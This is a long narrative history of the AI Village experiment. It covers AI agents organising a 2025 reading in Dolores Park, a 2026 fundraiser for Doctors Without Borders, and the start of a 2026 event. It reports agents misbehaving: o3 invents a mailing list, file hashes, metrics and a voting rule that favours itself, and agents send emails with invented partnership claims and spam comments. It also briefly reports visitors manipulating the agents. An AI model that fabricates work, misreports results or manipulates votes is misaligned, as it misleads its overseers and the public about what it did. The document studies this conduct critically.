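Ten minutes after Sonnet's email, a visitor in the chat offered to call the library for the agents. While working out with them what to say, the visitor noticed that the library takes bookings online, which the agents had missed despite trying to get the room for some time. They started to book it, but they also wanted to be able to call other venues themselves, so they tried to open accounts with Zoom, Google Voice, Twilio and the texting service TextNow. Gemini was still trying to get into TextNow after the agents had a park and no longer needed to call anyone.

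The library booking fell through. It probably could not have worked, because the room closes at 5:30 pm on Saturdays and the agents were planning a Saturday event at 7 pm. AI Digest's goal page mentions this clash in its entry for 26 May. The agents put a good deal of effort into the booking, and they may have known about the clash by then.

### A park without a permit

On 10 June (Day 70), Binksmith told the agents to stop spending time on venues, pick a public park, skip the permit, and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and the agents set the date for 18 June.

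Binksmith has since described this as a suggestion ("why don't you run it in a park?"), while AI Digest's goal page calls it a directive. The event depended on it, because the agents had been reading the parks department's website since 16 May but had kept looking for a room to book instead of planning an open-air reading. Holding the event outdoors also meant they didn't have to pay for a venue, work around its opening hours or send emails to book it.

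The advice about the permit was probably as important as the park. After the event, the agents planned a second gathering in Dolores Park for 29 June and tried to get a permit for it. AI Digest's timeline page *Holiday* reports that they needed a password for the city's booking system, asked the help desk for it, and heard nothing for more than 24 hours. With only eight days left in June, such a delay could have used up much of their remaining time.

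### The 93-person contact list

With the venue settled, the agents needed guests. Sonnet made a sign-up form and began to tweet about the event. Then o3 announced that the team had a mailing list of 93 people, but there was no such list. o3 also referred to its own alumni group on Slack, the workplace chat service, but that group didn't exist either.

o3 told Sonnet to look up the invented mailing list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". This arguably did more damage than the invention itself, which would have been a small problem if the other agents had asked to see the list. Until then, they had only o3's word that the list existed. The new file looked like an export and had a specific number in its name, so its being empty naturally suggested that somebody had lost the data.

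The agents then wrote the list into their memories and added more notes about it when their searches failed. Soon four sets of notes described the list as real. All of them originated in one remark by o3, but an agent reading its own notes the next morning could not tell. Its notes showed a task in progress, and its colleagues remembered the same task.

All four agents searched for the file for four days. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for some of the missing files. A hash is computed from a file's contents, so it can't be produced without the file. The agents kept searching even after several visitors told them that the list had never existed. Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from addresses in its own mailbox, but these belonged only to the agents and the help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues, and o3 added some San Francisco media outlets.

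Binksmith ended the search on 13 June (Day 73). By then the agents believed that people had filled in the sign-up form and that the responses had gone missing. He told them this was "categorically" incorrect: "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". According to the recap, the agents gave up after four days and accepted that the list had never existed.

His message may have worked where the visitors' had failed because the agents had learned to trust him. It may also have helped that he explained where the agents' notes had come from, so they could accept what he said without wondering about their memory. Visitors who said there was no list only contradicted the notes, and the agents had to choose which to believe. No one has tested this explanation, but it fits how easily the agents gave up the idea of the credit card, which Binksmith denied within the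 same session, before they had written much about it in their notes.

AI Digest's accounts give different dates for the list. In the recap, o3 invents it after choosing the park, so no earlier than 10 June. The goal page mentions it in the entry for Day 63 (3 June). There is some reason to doubt the earlier date, because the model that wrote the summaries could not see inside the agents' computer sessions, according to the notes to *AI Village dataset*, AI Digest's release of the full logs. Counting back four sessions from the time stamp on Binksmith's message gives 10 June. Four sessions are also eight hours, close to the "more than eight hours" per agent that Tekofsky later said the search took. A continuous search from 3 June would have taken nine sessions, or 18 hours. The recap's order is therefore more likely, although o3 could have mentioned a list a week earlier without anybody looking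 for it.

### How much of this was o3's fault

AI Digest blames o3 for most of the trouble with both the venue and the list, and suspects that the venue search would have gone better with one of the Claude models in charge. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that o3 could "poison the well" for the others. He said it had also appointed itself the Village's head of operations and from then on readily gave the other agents instructions. That helps explain why Sonnet acted on the request to look up the list without questioning it.

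He offered a tentative explanation for the inventions themselves. o3 tends to sound professional, and people in offices often say that they are checking the data or running a report. In the text that models learn from, a statement like that usually comes before an accurate result. o3 may have learned to make the statement without doing the work. This might pass almost unnoticed in an ordinary conversation with one user, but in the Village three other agents wrote down what o3 said.

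In one case, o3 stood to gain from something it made up. Around the end of the event, the agents voted on whether to replace it as leader. Opus wanted a new leader, Sonnet wanted to keep o3, and Gemini missed the vote because of technical problems. o3 said the stated rules counted a missing vote in favour of the current leader, but no such rules existed. The interviewer found this suspicious, while Binksmith thought o3 might just have been making up something that sounded businesslike again. The contact list is better evidence for Binksmith's view, because o3 gained nothing from it and spent four days on pointless work.

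The case against o3 is strong, but AI Digest somewhat overstates it. Sonnet made the empty file, and Opus and Gemini joined the search without having seen any names from the list. A more truthful leader would have prevented this mistake, but the agents still wouldn't have been in the habit of checking one another's claims. o4-mini also invented a word count, which suggests that another agent could have made the next false statement.

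### The sign-up forms

While the agents were searching for 93 guests who did not exist, they were also making it difficult for people to sign up. By 11 June (Day 71), they had created several forms, but none worked for the public. According to the goal page, this was partly because o3 kept posting links with part of the address missing, which led to an error page.

The agents were typing these long links from memory, and probably made the same kind of copying mistake as with their Google Drive files during the fundraiser. After dozens of attempts, visitors taught them to copy the link and paste it with Ctrl-V. According to the recap, someone also told Sonnet that the form didn't work, and Sonnet then fixed it.

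The agents continued to have trouble with links despite this lesson. On the night of the event, o3 was still struggling to paste one into the chat. In August, according to AI Digest's timeline, the agents lost two full days to a problem with the link for a different form, until a human found the right address.

o3 also tried to set up an invitation on Partiful, a site for organising parties, but the site wanted to verify a phone number by text message. Sonnet made an audience poll and never shared it. Its Twitter account was the most useful channel they had. It had passed 400 followers by the time AI Digest published its recap in July. Sonnet had used it to promote the event on a grand scale before there was any venue, website or form.

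On 16 June, two days before the event, the agents believed that nobody had signed up. Opus then opened the form's responses and found eight, some of which may have been there for days. The agents had looked for guests nearly everywhere else before making this basic check. Eight was still far short of 100, and most of the 23 people who came either signed up late or never used the form.

### Visitors who led the agents astray

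Visitors to the chat had pointed out the missing budget, offered to make the phone call, found the online booking, coached the agents through some of the tests websites use to keep out bots, and explained how to paste a link. Binksmith wrote in 2026 that this early generation of agents "needed hand-holding to get anywhere". But other visitors distracted the agents from the event.

Some visitors spread what AI Digest calls the "Liberation protocol", and the agents spent hours on it. AI Digest doesn't explain the term, but it probably refers to philosophical material about liberating AI consciousness that, according to the goal page, users posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. One visitor asked the agents for emails about budgies, and another encouraged them to look at pictures of cats. When a visitor proposed a mascot for the event, Opus responded enthusiastically and started designing one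 called Kibo-chan, but the agents never used it.

It is not always clear which of these were distractions. One visitor suggested that the agents keep diaries, and o3 did. AI Digest classes this as neutral, since a diary might help an agent that forgets everything outside its notes, or might just be another document to write. The second seems more likely, given how often the agents already wrote documents.

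The agents were poor at telling such visitors apart without help. A week after the event, a visitor called UnusualSquirrel introduced "7D OS", a scheme for organising work under seven headings, including Spirit and Void. Three other visitors warned that it was an attempt to manipulate the agents. o3 claimed that the team had tracked its "Mind/Body/Voice metrics since March" and had improved its speed by 18%, although the Village had only started in April. When pressed, o3 admitted that the document existed only in its private drafts. This time Opus and Sonnet said that they had never seen such a document.

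### Finding a facilitator

The agents needed a facilitator in the park to read the story aloud and count the votes. After the search for the contact list ended, the staff said they would supply someone, a friend of the Village's developers, to film the event and stream it on Twitch, a live video site. The agents had to find the facilitator themselves.

The agents found a facilitator more easily than a venue, for which they had sent eight emails without getting anything they could use. Opus emailed two people who had signed up on the form, and both agreed to do it. Meanwhile, Sonnet tweeted a request, and Larissa Schiavo also offered. The goal page lists her offer under 16 June, but Schiavo dates the tweet and her offer to 17 June, the day before the event, and her emails carry that date.

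The difference probably came from whom the agents asked. A venue that gets an odd request from an unknown sender has good reason to ignore it, whereas the people on the form had already decided they wanted to see an event organised by AI. Schiavo hadn't heard about this event but was vaguely aware of the Village, and she worked with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Her agreement is good evidence that agents can recruit help from people already interested in them, but weak evidence of how a stranger with no interest in AI would have responded.

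Schiavo volunteered mostly because she was curious, free that evening, and comfortable with public speaking. She expected that other people would take the request for spam, or would agree and then not turn up. She seems not to have known about the two people who had said yes to Opus. She also thought that if people and AI systems will need to cooperate one day, it could help to have some early examples of a human answering a harmless request in good faith. She was not sure that volunteering would make the agents happy, because she is uncertain whether current models have any welfare to consider.

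Sonnet soon replied to her offer by email, asking her to come to the flat southern part of Dolores Park, near the toilets at 20th Street, by 6:30 pm for an event from 7 to 8 pm. She would read *Resonance* aloud, take the audience through three votes and lead a short discussion afterwards, while another human filmed and "the AI team" ran the event remotely. Sonnet signed the email as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and didn't mention Claude Sinclair. It correctly predicted that 20 to 25 people would come, about three times the number of sign-ups Opus had found the day before.

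Sonnet was the most reliable of the agents and the one Schiavo found most helpful, but its email also promised a "comprehensive facilitation guide with step-by-step instructions" that, she notes, never materialised. The missing guide did much less damage than o3's list, since she could manage with the slides alone.

Sonnet had asked Schiavo whether she could chat that day to go over the details. When she hadn't replied after 17 minutes, which their notes called a reasonable wait, the agents listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and considered an urgent follow-up. Schiavo found the phrase flattering and rather alarming. She wrote back at 1:25 that afternoon, but the agents were already offline, and she set out for the park the next evening without a confirmation.

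## The reading in Dolores Park, 18 June 2025

The agents held their reading on a Wednesday evening. Schiavo read, a friend of the Village's developers filmed, and the agents took part from their own computers through the chat. They normally ran from 11 am and could attend only because there was an evening session that day. They came online at 6 pm, an hour before the reading started, and o3 was still active in the chat shortly before 9. AI Digest calls the reading the first AI-organised event, a claim that would be hard to verify.

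### Setting up in the park

Schiavo had very little information. She sent three emails. The first, on 17 June, went unanswered, and in the last she was still asking for the guide. She had also asked for a call, assuming the agents couldn't make one, to see what would happen if she pressed them.

She received the slides, two posters and a QR code at 6:08 pm on the day of the reading, eight minutes after the agents came online. That left her less than an hour to look at the story before performing it, and she spent part of that time getting to the park and setting up.

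The QR code did not work. According to AI Digest's recap, Opus had tried to make a code for the presentation but used the wrong file. This was probably the same code. The agents may have wanted guests to follow the slides on their own phones, but the failure mattered little because Schiavo was going to read everything aloud.

The agents' other preparations that day were of mixed value. o3 made a poster that was a solid block of yellow. Gemini confirmed that the team had no money, looked at Twitter and the time zone, and gave up on checking the weather. Opus found that the weather was pleasant and drafted backup plans. Sonnet tweeted the link to the Twitch stream, which was probably the most useful task because it let people outside San Francisco watch. Gemini and Opus both looked up attendance predictions. AI Digest gives Gemini's as "21% of 100 people", which could mean 21 guests (very close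 to the real number) or a 21% chance of getting 100.

Getting online in the park was a bigger problem than any of these. Dolores Park has very poor mobile reception, and Schiavo needed a connection to reach the agents, so she brought her own Starlink, a portable satellite internet dish, along with her laptop. The person filming arrived on time at 6:30. Schiavo used her AirPods, Apple's wireless earphones, as a microphone so Twitch viewers could hear her. In May the agents had compared the audio-visual equipment of venues they couldn't afford, but in the park they relied on what two volunteers brought.

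Shortly before the start, Schiavo asked in the Village chat whether to begin at 7:05 instead of 7:00. The agents agreed, and she began at 7:05. She could have decided this alone, but she was trying to make clear to everyone that she was only the facilitator.

### Three votes

At the first of the three votes in *Resonance*, Schiavo counted the people in favour of each option and said the numbers aloud so that the agents could follow the vote through the stream.

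This was considerate, but it probably did not work quite as she intended. The agents could have opened the stream in a browser, but they could not hear it, so a spoken number could reach them only through captions or if somebody typed it into the chat. Schiavo was in the chat, as were people who could hear the stream, so they could have told the agents the result. None of the accounts mentions an agent getting a count directly from the stream.

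The two descriptions of the audience's choices agree on the first and last votes but not on the one in between.

| Vote | Schiavo's account | AI Digest's goal page |
|---|---|---|
| First | Elian hides the power and works in the shadows | "CONCEAL" |
| Second | Elian gives up on rebellion and joins the government side | "TRUST MAYA" |
| Third | Elian awakens everyone's sensitivity to flux | "IGNITE" |

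At the second vote, the audience had to decide whether Elian should bring a friend, Maya, into the rebellion or join the authorities. Schiavo's account, in which the audience chose the authorities, is more likely to be right than the goal page's. She counted the votes and read out the next part of the story, in which Elian discovers that the regulators are covering up large-scale inequality. That would follow naturally if Elian had just gone to work for them. The goal page is a language model's summary and could repeat an error that somebody typed into the chat. It is also possible that the audience chose Maya and the slides led to the other branch, since Schiavo found several dead ends in the deck.

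In the third vote, everyone in the park chose to have Elian give every citizen the ability to sense flux rather than reset the city's energy grid. The story ends with the citizens gaining power and forcing the city's government to be more open.

Schiavo did not think much of *Resonance* as fiction. She compared it to the dystopian novels teenagers have been reading for the past 20 years, with the added moralising and positivity that language models tend to produce. The audience chuckled at some points that may not have been meant to be funny. But they stayed and voted and, according to the staff's recap, also bantered with the agents.

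### The branch that made no sense

The worst technical fault of the evening came straight after the first vote. Schiavo counted the votes and moved to the slide for the winning option, but what came next did not fit the story. Her copy of the deck was read-only, so she told the agents in the Village chat what was wrong and asked them to fix it. After a bit of fiddling, as she puts it, the agents got into the slides and made some edits while the audience waited, and then she read on.

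According to AI Digest's goal page, the fault was a slide with missing content, which Claude Opus 4 rewrote live. In their recap, the staff also credit Opus with a live correction. Schiavo writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "provided the most help during the plot hole discovery".

Both accounts may well be true. Sonnet could have talked Schiavo through the problem in the chat while Opus typed the new text. Schiavo could see who was answering her, while AI Digest's staff could see which agent was working on the slides. She also had reason to notice Sonnet, the only agent that had emailed her. If only one agent edited the slides, it was probably Opus.

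A guest posted in the chat about the free pizza at 7:52 pm (converted from the page's UTC time stamp). The whole reading, all three votes, the repair and most of the pizza episode therefore fitted into 47 minutes, so the audience can't have waited very long for the repair.

That was quick for agents that had needed days to send an email with an attachment or share a working link, but this task suited them much better. A person had found the fault and told them about it while they were online, and the fix mainly required writing a short piece of story, which these models do easily. They already had the deck, and changes to a shared Google Slides file appear for everyone who has it open, so they didn't need to send Schiavo anything.

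The agents could have found the fault earlier by going through the story themselves. Three votes with two options each allow eight sequences of choices, and checking the slides for each one, screenshot by screenshot, would have been tedious but not difficult. Schiavo's reading seems to have been the first proper test of this branch.

Before the event, she had used o3 and o3-pro most often for everyday tasks because she liked their matter-of-fact style. In the Village that evening, she found o3 bossy, and it kept insisting that it could phone her or go to the park and read the story itself. She thought Sonnet behaved like a teammate she would be glad to have on a group project. She was somewhat embarrassed to notice that this made her want to use Claude more, though she expected to go on using the models much as before. Her reaction is a small sign that an agent's manner as a colleague can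 affect which company's product people prefer.

### Who came

AI Digest's recap puts attendance at 23. Schiavo writes "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another, and the goal page gives about 25. These figures hardly conflict, since 23 sounds like a count and the others are clearly estimates. If the 23 leaves out Schiavo and the person filming, the total would also be 25.

Most of the guests were people Schiavo already knew, including her fiancé and Rosie Campbell, one of her bosses at the AI welfare organisation Eleos. Others were interested in AI safety. One guest said they had flown in from Austin, Texas, for the event. At least one guest, who used the name imago, also wrote in the Village chat.

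The agents had aimed for 100 people, and 23 came. Schiavo had volunteered only the day before, and she mostly knew the crowd, so it seems likely that many of them came because of her rather than the agents' own outreach. If "mostly" means more than half, at most 11 of the 23 were people she didn't know.

The agents may deserve credit for more than eleven guests, however. Some of Schiavo's acquaintances may have signed up before she was involved, since people in one city who care about AI safety tend to know each other and follow the same projects. The agents arguably deserve credit for the guests she brought too, since they recruited her with a tweet, and human organisers routinely rely on a host with plenty of friends. This argument is weaker because the agents didn't choose her for her friends. They asked for anyone who could read a story aloud, and were lucky that someone with her connections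 answered.

The agents reached almost no one who wasn't already interested in AI. The only known exceptions were the runners who came across the event and gave the group their pizza. Similarly, most of the money in the fundraiser came from people watching the experiment. A few of these people were very keen, as the guest from Austin shows. But the agents' online followers were spread over many places, and only those near San Francisco could easily get to the park on a Wednesday evening.

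The agents had also left themselves very little time to advertise. They searched for the imaginary mailing list until Friday 13 June, which left two ordinary sessions, on 16 and 17 June, or about four hours in total, to concentrate on real guests before the day of the event. Given that, 23 people is a respectable number. It was also well above the eight sign-ups that Opus had found, whereas AI Digest's 2026 event drew 15 guests after more than 70 people had signed up.

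### The free pizza

After the story ended, Schiavo asked in the chat what everyone should do next. By her account, the agents decided that she should get some food as a thank-you. AI Digest traces the idea to a visitor in the chat, who suggested that the agents order food for the participants. Schiavo proposed cheese pizza because it is easy to find, order and share.

Opus tried to order it. The agents went from one food delivery site to another, including DoorDash, but could not pay because they had no credit card or money. Schiavo had expected this and was curious to see them try.

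While they were still trying, a man in running clothes came over the hill. He said his running group had bought far too much cheese pizza for its annual picnic, and he offered some to Schiavo's group. She accepted, and he returned with boxes from Costco.

The agents had nothing to do with the pizza. AI Digest says that the runners had been sitting out of earshot and had no connection with the event. imago also told Opus in the chat: "You didn't order anything, none of us went out for any". This was helpful because Opus had been trying to order cheese pizza just before some appeared, and it could easily have written in its notes that the order went through. The mailing list had entered the agents' memories on much less evidence.

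Schiavo found the timing uncanny. She joked that an agent might have lured the runners away from their picnic with faked phone calls from their spouses, or that she might be living in a simulation where somebody was rewarding her for being entertaining. She didn't believe either explanation, and the agents could not make phone calls. The timing was a coincidence, but the food wasn't very surprising, since cheese pizza is about the most likely food for a large group to have left over in a park.

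Witnesses differ on whether there were two pizzas or three. Schiavo and the staff's recap give three, while imago and the goal page give two. The recap links to Schiavo's account and the goal page quotes imago, so there may be only two independent accounts. Three seems slightly more likely, because Schiavo took up the offer herself and specifically remembers three boxes, although she wrote some days later and imago wrote within minutes of the pizza's arrival.

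Schiavo proposed giving Claude a prepaid credit card next time, "just to see what happens". A card would have removed the obstacle that stopped the agents that evening, but they might still have had to get through a delivery site's forms and describe a spot in a large park to a driver.

### The survey and the second picnic

After the event, the agents sent out a survey asking how satisfied people were with the story and what flavour of cake they liked. They had decided in the chat that there should be a follow-up with cake on a Sunday. Schiavo was amused by how much they seemed to want everyone to have cake.

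Thirteen people replied, according to AI Digest's page on the following week. That is more than half the number of guests in the park, though some replies may have come from people watching on Twitch. The page doesn't give their ratings of the story, but it reports that nine of them wanted the agents to take turns as leader, with the remaining votes scattered among individual agents. o3 had recently invented a voting rule that would have kept it in charge, but it accepted this result and drew up the rota, with Sonnet leading from 24 to 29 June and o3 itself last.

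The agents planned the picnic for Sunday 29 June, from 2 to 4 pm, again in Dolores Park and on Twitch. This time, Schiavo offered to buy a cake, cutlery and plates and to give $100 for other supplies, and Eleos offered $250. Schiavo asked the agents for a shopping list by the evening of Friday 27 June and said she would drop any absurd requests and add obvious omissions. She was still waiting for the list when she published her account, but promised that there would at least be cake.

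By 25 June the agents' attempt to get a park permit had stalled because they lacked a password, and they turned to other projects. According to AI Digest's timeline, they started a new goal on 26 June, three days before the picnic, in which each agent had to open an online shop and compete for the highest profit. On Friday 27 June, the day Schiavo wanted her list, visitors were giving the agents invented market news about squirrel merchandise, and the agents believed it. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* describes that session and then the events of Monday 30 June, without mentioning a picnic.

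The encore picnic probably took place. In their July recap, the staff wrote that the June event had "an encore picnic". The timeline's running hours are weak evidence for it too. The timeline lists 31 hours for the shop competition, which covered 14 weekdays, and two hours a day would make only 28. A Sunday session for the picnic would explain the other three hours, but so would a few sessions that ran late.

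Little else is known about the afternoon. It is unclear how many people came or whether the agents ever sent a shopping list. The $100 and the $250 were offers, and how much of either was spent is also unknown. If there was a cake, Schiavo or Eleos most likely paid for it, since the agents still had no money of their own.

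## The 2026 fundraiser: $510 from more capable agents

On 2 April 2026, the Village's first anniversary, Binksmith gave a team of newer agents the same goal as the year before, to choose a charity together and raise as much money as possible for it. They built much more than the 2025 agents had, including a 29-page website, games and videos, but raised about a quarter as much money. By then the public could no longer write in the agents' chat.

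### Closing the chat

The staff closed the chat to visitors in the summer of 2025, during the competition between online shops that followed the park reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro later described the competition in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. A note by the human editors says the staff wanted to see what strategies the agents would adopt, and how well they would carry them out, without human advice. Binksmith similarly says that newer models could act without close guidance, and that with the visitors gone the staff could be fairly confident a strategy was the agents' own idea.

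The chat probably closed in the first half of July, but the exact date is uncertain. Tekofsky writes that it closed midway through the competition, which ran from 26 June to 15 July. It was probably still open on 30 June, when AI Digest reports that someone called paleink worked out that Claude Opus 4 couldn't create its shop because the name was too long. According to Binksmith's FAQ, however, visitors wrote in the chat until August. The staff at first treated the closed chat as an experiment and may have reopened it for a while, but Tekofsky describes July to September as a period with no humans in the chat, so August is more likely a mistake.

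### The team and the charity

The agents' posts exaggerate the size of the team. AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, published on Dev.to, a blogging site for software developers, describes "a team of 12 autonomous language model agents". But the Village had two chat rooms by then, one for the most capable model from each leading company and one for all the others. Binksmith left the second room out to keep the team closer to the four agents of 2025, and the agents in that room spent April on a role-playing game. His opening message appears in AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026).

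Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly all the fundraising. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined late and were on the team by 22 April, two days before the campaign ended.

The two campaigns also ran for about the same number of hours. AI Digest lists 66 hours for 2025 and 93 for 2026, but the 93 seems to include weekends, when the agents don't run. Its timeline similarly gives 36 hours for a 12-day goal in September 2025, which is three hours for every day including the weekend. The 2026 campaign covered 17 weekdays, or 68 hours at four hours a day. Tekofsky writes that the staff had aimed for a similar number of hours.

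Binksmith recommended a charity that people would recognise, and the agents chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF, from its French initials), which provides emergency medical care in wars and epidemics. The 2025 agents had instead relied on GiveWell's estimates of cost-effectiveness. Opus 4.6 set up the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, on the giving site Every.org and asked for $5,000 (Claude Opus 46 Model, 2026). Donors could also give through the charity's own page, and the agents didn't handle the money in either case.

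### Websites, games and a tracker

The campaign website had a trivia game about the charity, a memory game about medical supplies and a live question-and-answer page. The agents also made a quiz about the Village, wrote guides to getting an employer to match a donation, and wrote a poem together that they planned to release when donations reached $500. Opus made a promotional video for YouTube, which Tekofsky recommends watching with the sound on because it is so funny. In *New YouTube Video* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), published on Dev.to, Gemini offered donors code reviews and custom scripts.

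The most useful thing the agents built may have been the tracker, a file that other programs could read, with the total and the number of donors taken directly from the two donation sites. In 2025 the agents had kept these numbers in their own notes, and at least one sum was wrong. A commenter called traverse told them that people would trust the total more if they saw it on several independent platforms, and the agents adopted this as a strategy. These posts were weak evidence because they all came from the same agents. The links to the donation sites' own data were much better evidence.

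Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote AI Digest's summary of the campaign, called the fundraising "genuinely impressive". The same model was one of the fundraisers, so its praise carries less weight. Still, these agents clearly had far less trouble using computers than the 2025 team.

The agents also did some busywork. GPT-5.4 monitored the Village by repeatedly searching its history, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox so that nobody gives you a new task. In the last days, it changed "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of web pages. Kimi copied the others' habit of posting on message boards for agents and then mostly waited.

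### Promotion to other AIs

The agents did most of their promotion on sites for AI agents. One was ClawPrint, a blogging platform with 37 writers and 3,366 posts. Opus wrote 187,270 of the platform's 187,460 comments, or about 56 per post. If Opus posted all of them during the campaign's 68 hours, it averaged one every 1.3 seconds, so it must have used a script instead of clicking through the site.

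AI agents usually can't donate, but some have a person behind them who can, and Gemini asked agents to tell "your humans" about the campaign. This seems to have worked at least once, when a Claude Opus 4.6 from outside the Village donated together with "his principal Evan", who had met the Village's agents during an earlier goal. Another donor, AliKelDev, had previously helped Gemini verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Both contacts predate the fundraiser or came from outside it, so these donations are weak evidence that the 187,270 comments raised money.

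Gemini noticed that the agents on these sites were talking to themselves in circles, and it noted which threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, it garbled this into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation", with a long list of forbidden threads.

GPT-5.4 ended up with barely 10 followers on Twitter, where the potential donors were human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 177 after three weeks in 2025. Tekofsky considers the Sonnet models the Village's best marketers, but in 2026 Sonnet 4.6 was writing its sharpest lines for an agents' version of the message board 4chan. The team might have done better if GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 had swapped jobs.

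### The EA Forum and the rule against outreach

The agents did approach humans in the first days. On 2 April, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) asked for donations in a comment on *Open thread* (Tremlett, 2026), an EA Forum thread for people to introduce themselves and ask questions. The agent claimed that "EA-aligned analysis" ranked gifts to MSF among the most effective, but cited no analysis. It also listed DeepSeek as a collaborator, although the Village's DeepSeek agent was in the other room.

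Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) added two updates there, on 3 and 7 April. In the first, it thanked everyone who had "read, upvoted, or supported" the campaign. Readers seem to have voted the first update down to −8 and the second to −4. One commenter asked the agents to read the forum's rules, saying that their comments might be spam and that they had not explained what MSF had to do with effective altruism.

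Around this time Binksmith ordered "No unsolicited outreach to humans", including posts on websites that had not shown interest in them. The rule originated in 2025, when Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most with invented claims about partnerships or users, and some people received the agents' thank-you messages as spam. According to *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), the order made the agents abandon several plans and focus entirely on sites that welcomed them. Gemini dropped a post for IndieHackers, a site for people who run small online businesses, and treated the EA Forum and Hacker News as off limits. Moderators at Hashnode, another blogging site, had already deleted one of Gemini's posts.

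On 14 April the staff introduced a tool for requesting exceptions. A bug lost all of that day's requests, and Tekofsky fixed it the next day. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), gemini-3-1-pro reported that the team was still waiting for answers about Reddit, GitHub and the EA Forum. Binksmith explains that the staff approve a message only if it would provide substantial value to its recipient. An appeal for money is hard to justify under that rule, because the benefit goes to the charity's patients. The agents needed no approval to contact other AIs.

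### The wrong record

For the first 12 days, the agents believed that the 2025 team had raised $232, a figure they had found on one of Sonnet's pages. On Friday 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro celebrated a total of $235 in *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed* and announced that the campaign would end that afternoon, but the campaign continued for two more weeks.

On 14 April, Binksmith told them the real total was $1,984. They accepted this at once, and Gemini rewrote an earlier post. In *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (2026), gemini-3-1-pro admitted the "major misconception" and gave the correct figures for both 2025 charities. The agents could have found these figures without help, since AI Digest's public timeline includes the total and they had a tool for searching the Village's history. But they had a number from a real page and apparently saw no reason to search.

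As with the 93-person contact list, every agent accepted a number without checking it. This time the mistake did much less harm. The agents had a $5,000 target to pursue in any case, and donations came in at about the same rate before and after the correction.

### How the total grew

| Date in 2026 | Total | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | $65 | 2 |
| 7 April | $115 | 3 |
| 9 April | $205 | 5 |
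| 10 April | $235 | 6 |
| 14 April | $300 | not given |
| 14 April or soon after | $320 | 12 |
| Later in April | $350 | 14 |
| 24 April | $510 | 17 |

These figures come from the agents' posts, except for the $300 and the final total, which come from AI Digest. The Every.org page shows $505. The other $5 probably came through the charity's own page, which the tracker included in its total.

The donors' messages again read like fan mail. One donor wrote "You guys are precious!!" and another congratulated the agents on their anniversary and sent them a poem, though two mentioned that the cause was good.

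The campaign probably cost more per dollar raised than the first one. Binksmith puts the Village's running costs in 2026 at about $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents. If every agent cost the same, four agents working for 17 days would cost about $2,000, or four dollars for every dollar raised, compared with $1.50 to $1.90 in 2025. The most capable models probably cost more than average.

### Why the total fell by 74%

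Tekofsky published AI Digest's explanation of the fundraiser's result on 27 May, according to the archive of the project's newsletter, AI Village (2026). She thinks the main reason is that fewer people were excited to follow along. She adds that people could no longer help the agents in the chat, and that an AI-run fundraiser had lost some of its novelty now that people use agents at work.

All of this is plausible, but Tekofsky gives no viewer numbers, and a smaller audience would explain only part of the drop in donations. The two 2025 pages had 26 donors in total, who gave $76 each on average. In 2026, 17 donors gave $30 each on average. The number of donors fell by about a third and the average gift by 61%. If the 17 donors had given as much on average as those in 2025, they would have raised about $1,300 instead of $510. The gifts could have been smaller because the audience was less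 enthusiastic, or because two or three generous donors were missing.

Chance may therefore have played a large part. After about two weeks, the campaigns were fairly close, with roughly $400 in 2025 and $300 in 2026. The 2025 total then jumped by about $1,300, which remains unexplained, and would otherwise have ended at about $680. Even the drop from 26 donors to 17 is weak evidence of a real difference, since two equally popular campaigns would differ by that much about one time in five.

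The effect of the closed chat is hard to separate from that of the smaller audience, because people presumably came partly to talk to the agents. The agents still had some human help. A supporter called Minuteandone did some of what dozens of chat visitors had done for the first campaign. They told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible, and suggested making a game. They also found broken links and objected that the website's thank-you letters were misleading because they didn't come from the agents. The agents fixed the problems quickly.

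Tekofsky attributes the agents' focus on other AIs to the week they had just spent talking to agents outside the Village, but she doesn't mention the rule against outreach. The focus may have started that way, but Gemini wrote in its posts that the agents decided to concentrate on sites for AI agents because of Binksmith's order. The 2025 agents could post and email as they liked. Their outreach raised little money as far as anyone can tell, so the rule may not have reduced the 2026 total much, but it makes that total a poor measure of what the newer agents could have raised.

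The choice of charity might also have mattered. Many of the Village's followers have ties to effective altruism and may have been keener to give to a charity that GiveWell recommends. The evidence for this is weak and consists mainly of the one reply on the EA Forum.

Tekofsky asks whether the 2025 models were better fundraisers and answers "Obviously not!" She is right that the newer models can do more, but it is less obvious whether they are better at getting strangers to donate, because neither team showed much sign of doing so.

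### A comparison that could separate the causes

AI Digest would need to run the different conditions at the same time. It could set up four teams with the same charity and outreach rules, one for each combination of old or new models and an open or closed chat. The website would show each new visitor one team at random, along with that team's donation page. AI Digest could then measure the effect of the models by comparing old and new ones under the same chat rule, and the effect of the visitors by comparing open and closed chats with the same models. Novelty would be equal for all four teams. To test the charity or the outreach rule, AI Digest would have to vary those in the same way.

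The old models might no longer be available, since AI companies shut models down. With so few donors, one large gift can determine the total, so AI Digest would also have to repeat the test several times and compare the share of visitors who gave. It would be much easier to use a separate donation link for each platform, which would at least show whether any of the money came from ClawPrint.

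## The 2026 event: a hired venue, a budget and an assigned organiser

On Monday 8 June 2026, a little over six weeks after the second fundraiser ended, Tekofsky asked a new team of agents to organise a second in-person event, at a venue in San Francisco, and to bring "as many excited people along as possible". They held it that Saturday, 13 June, and 15 people came. Unlike the 2025 agents, they had a budget and an organiser from the start.

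### Schiavo's job

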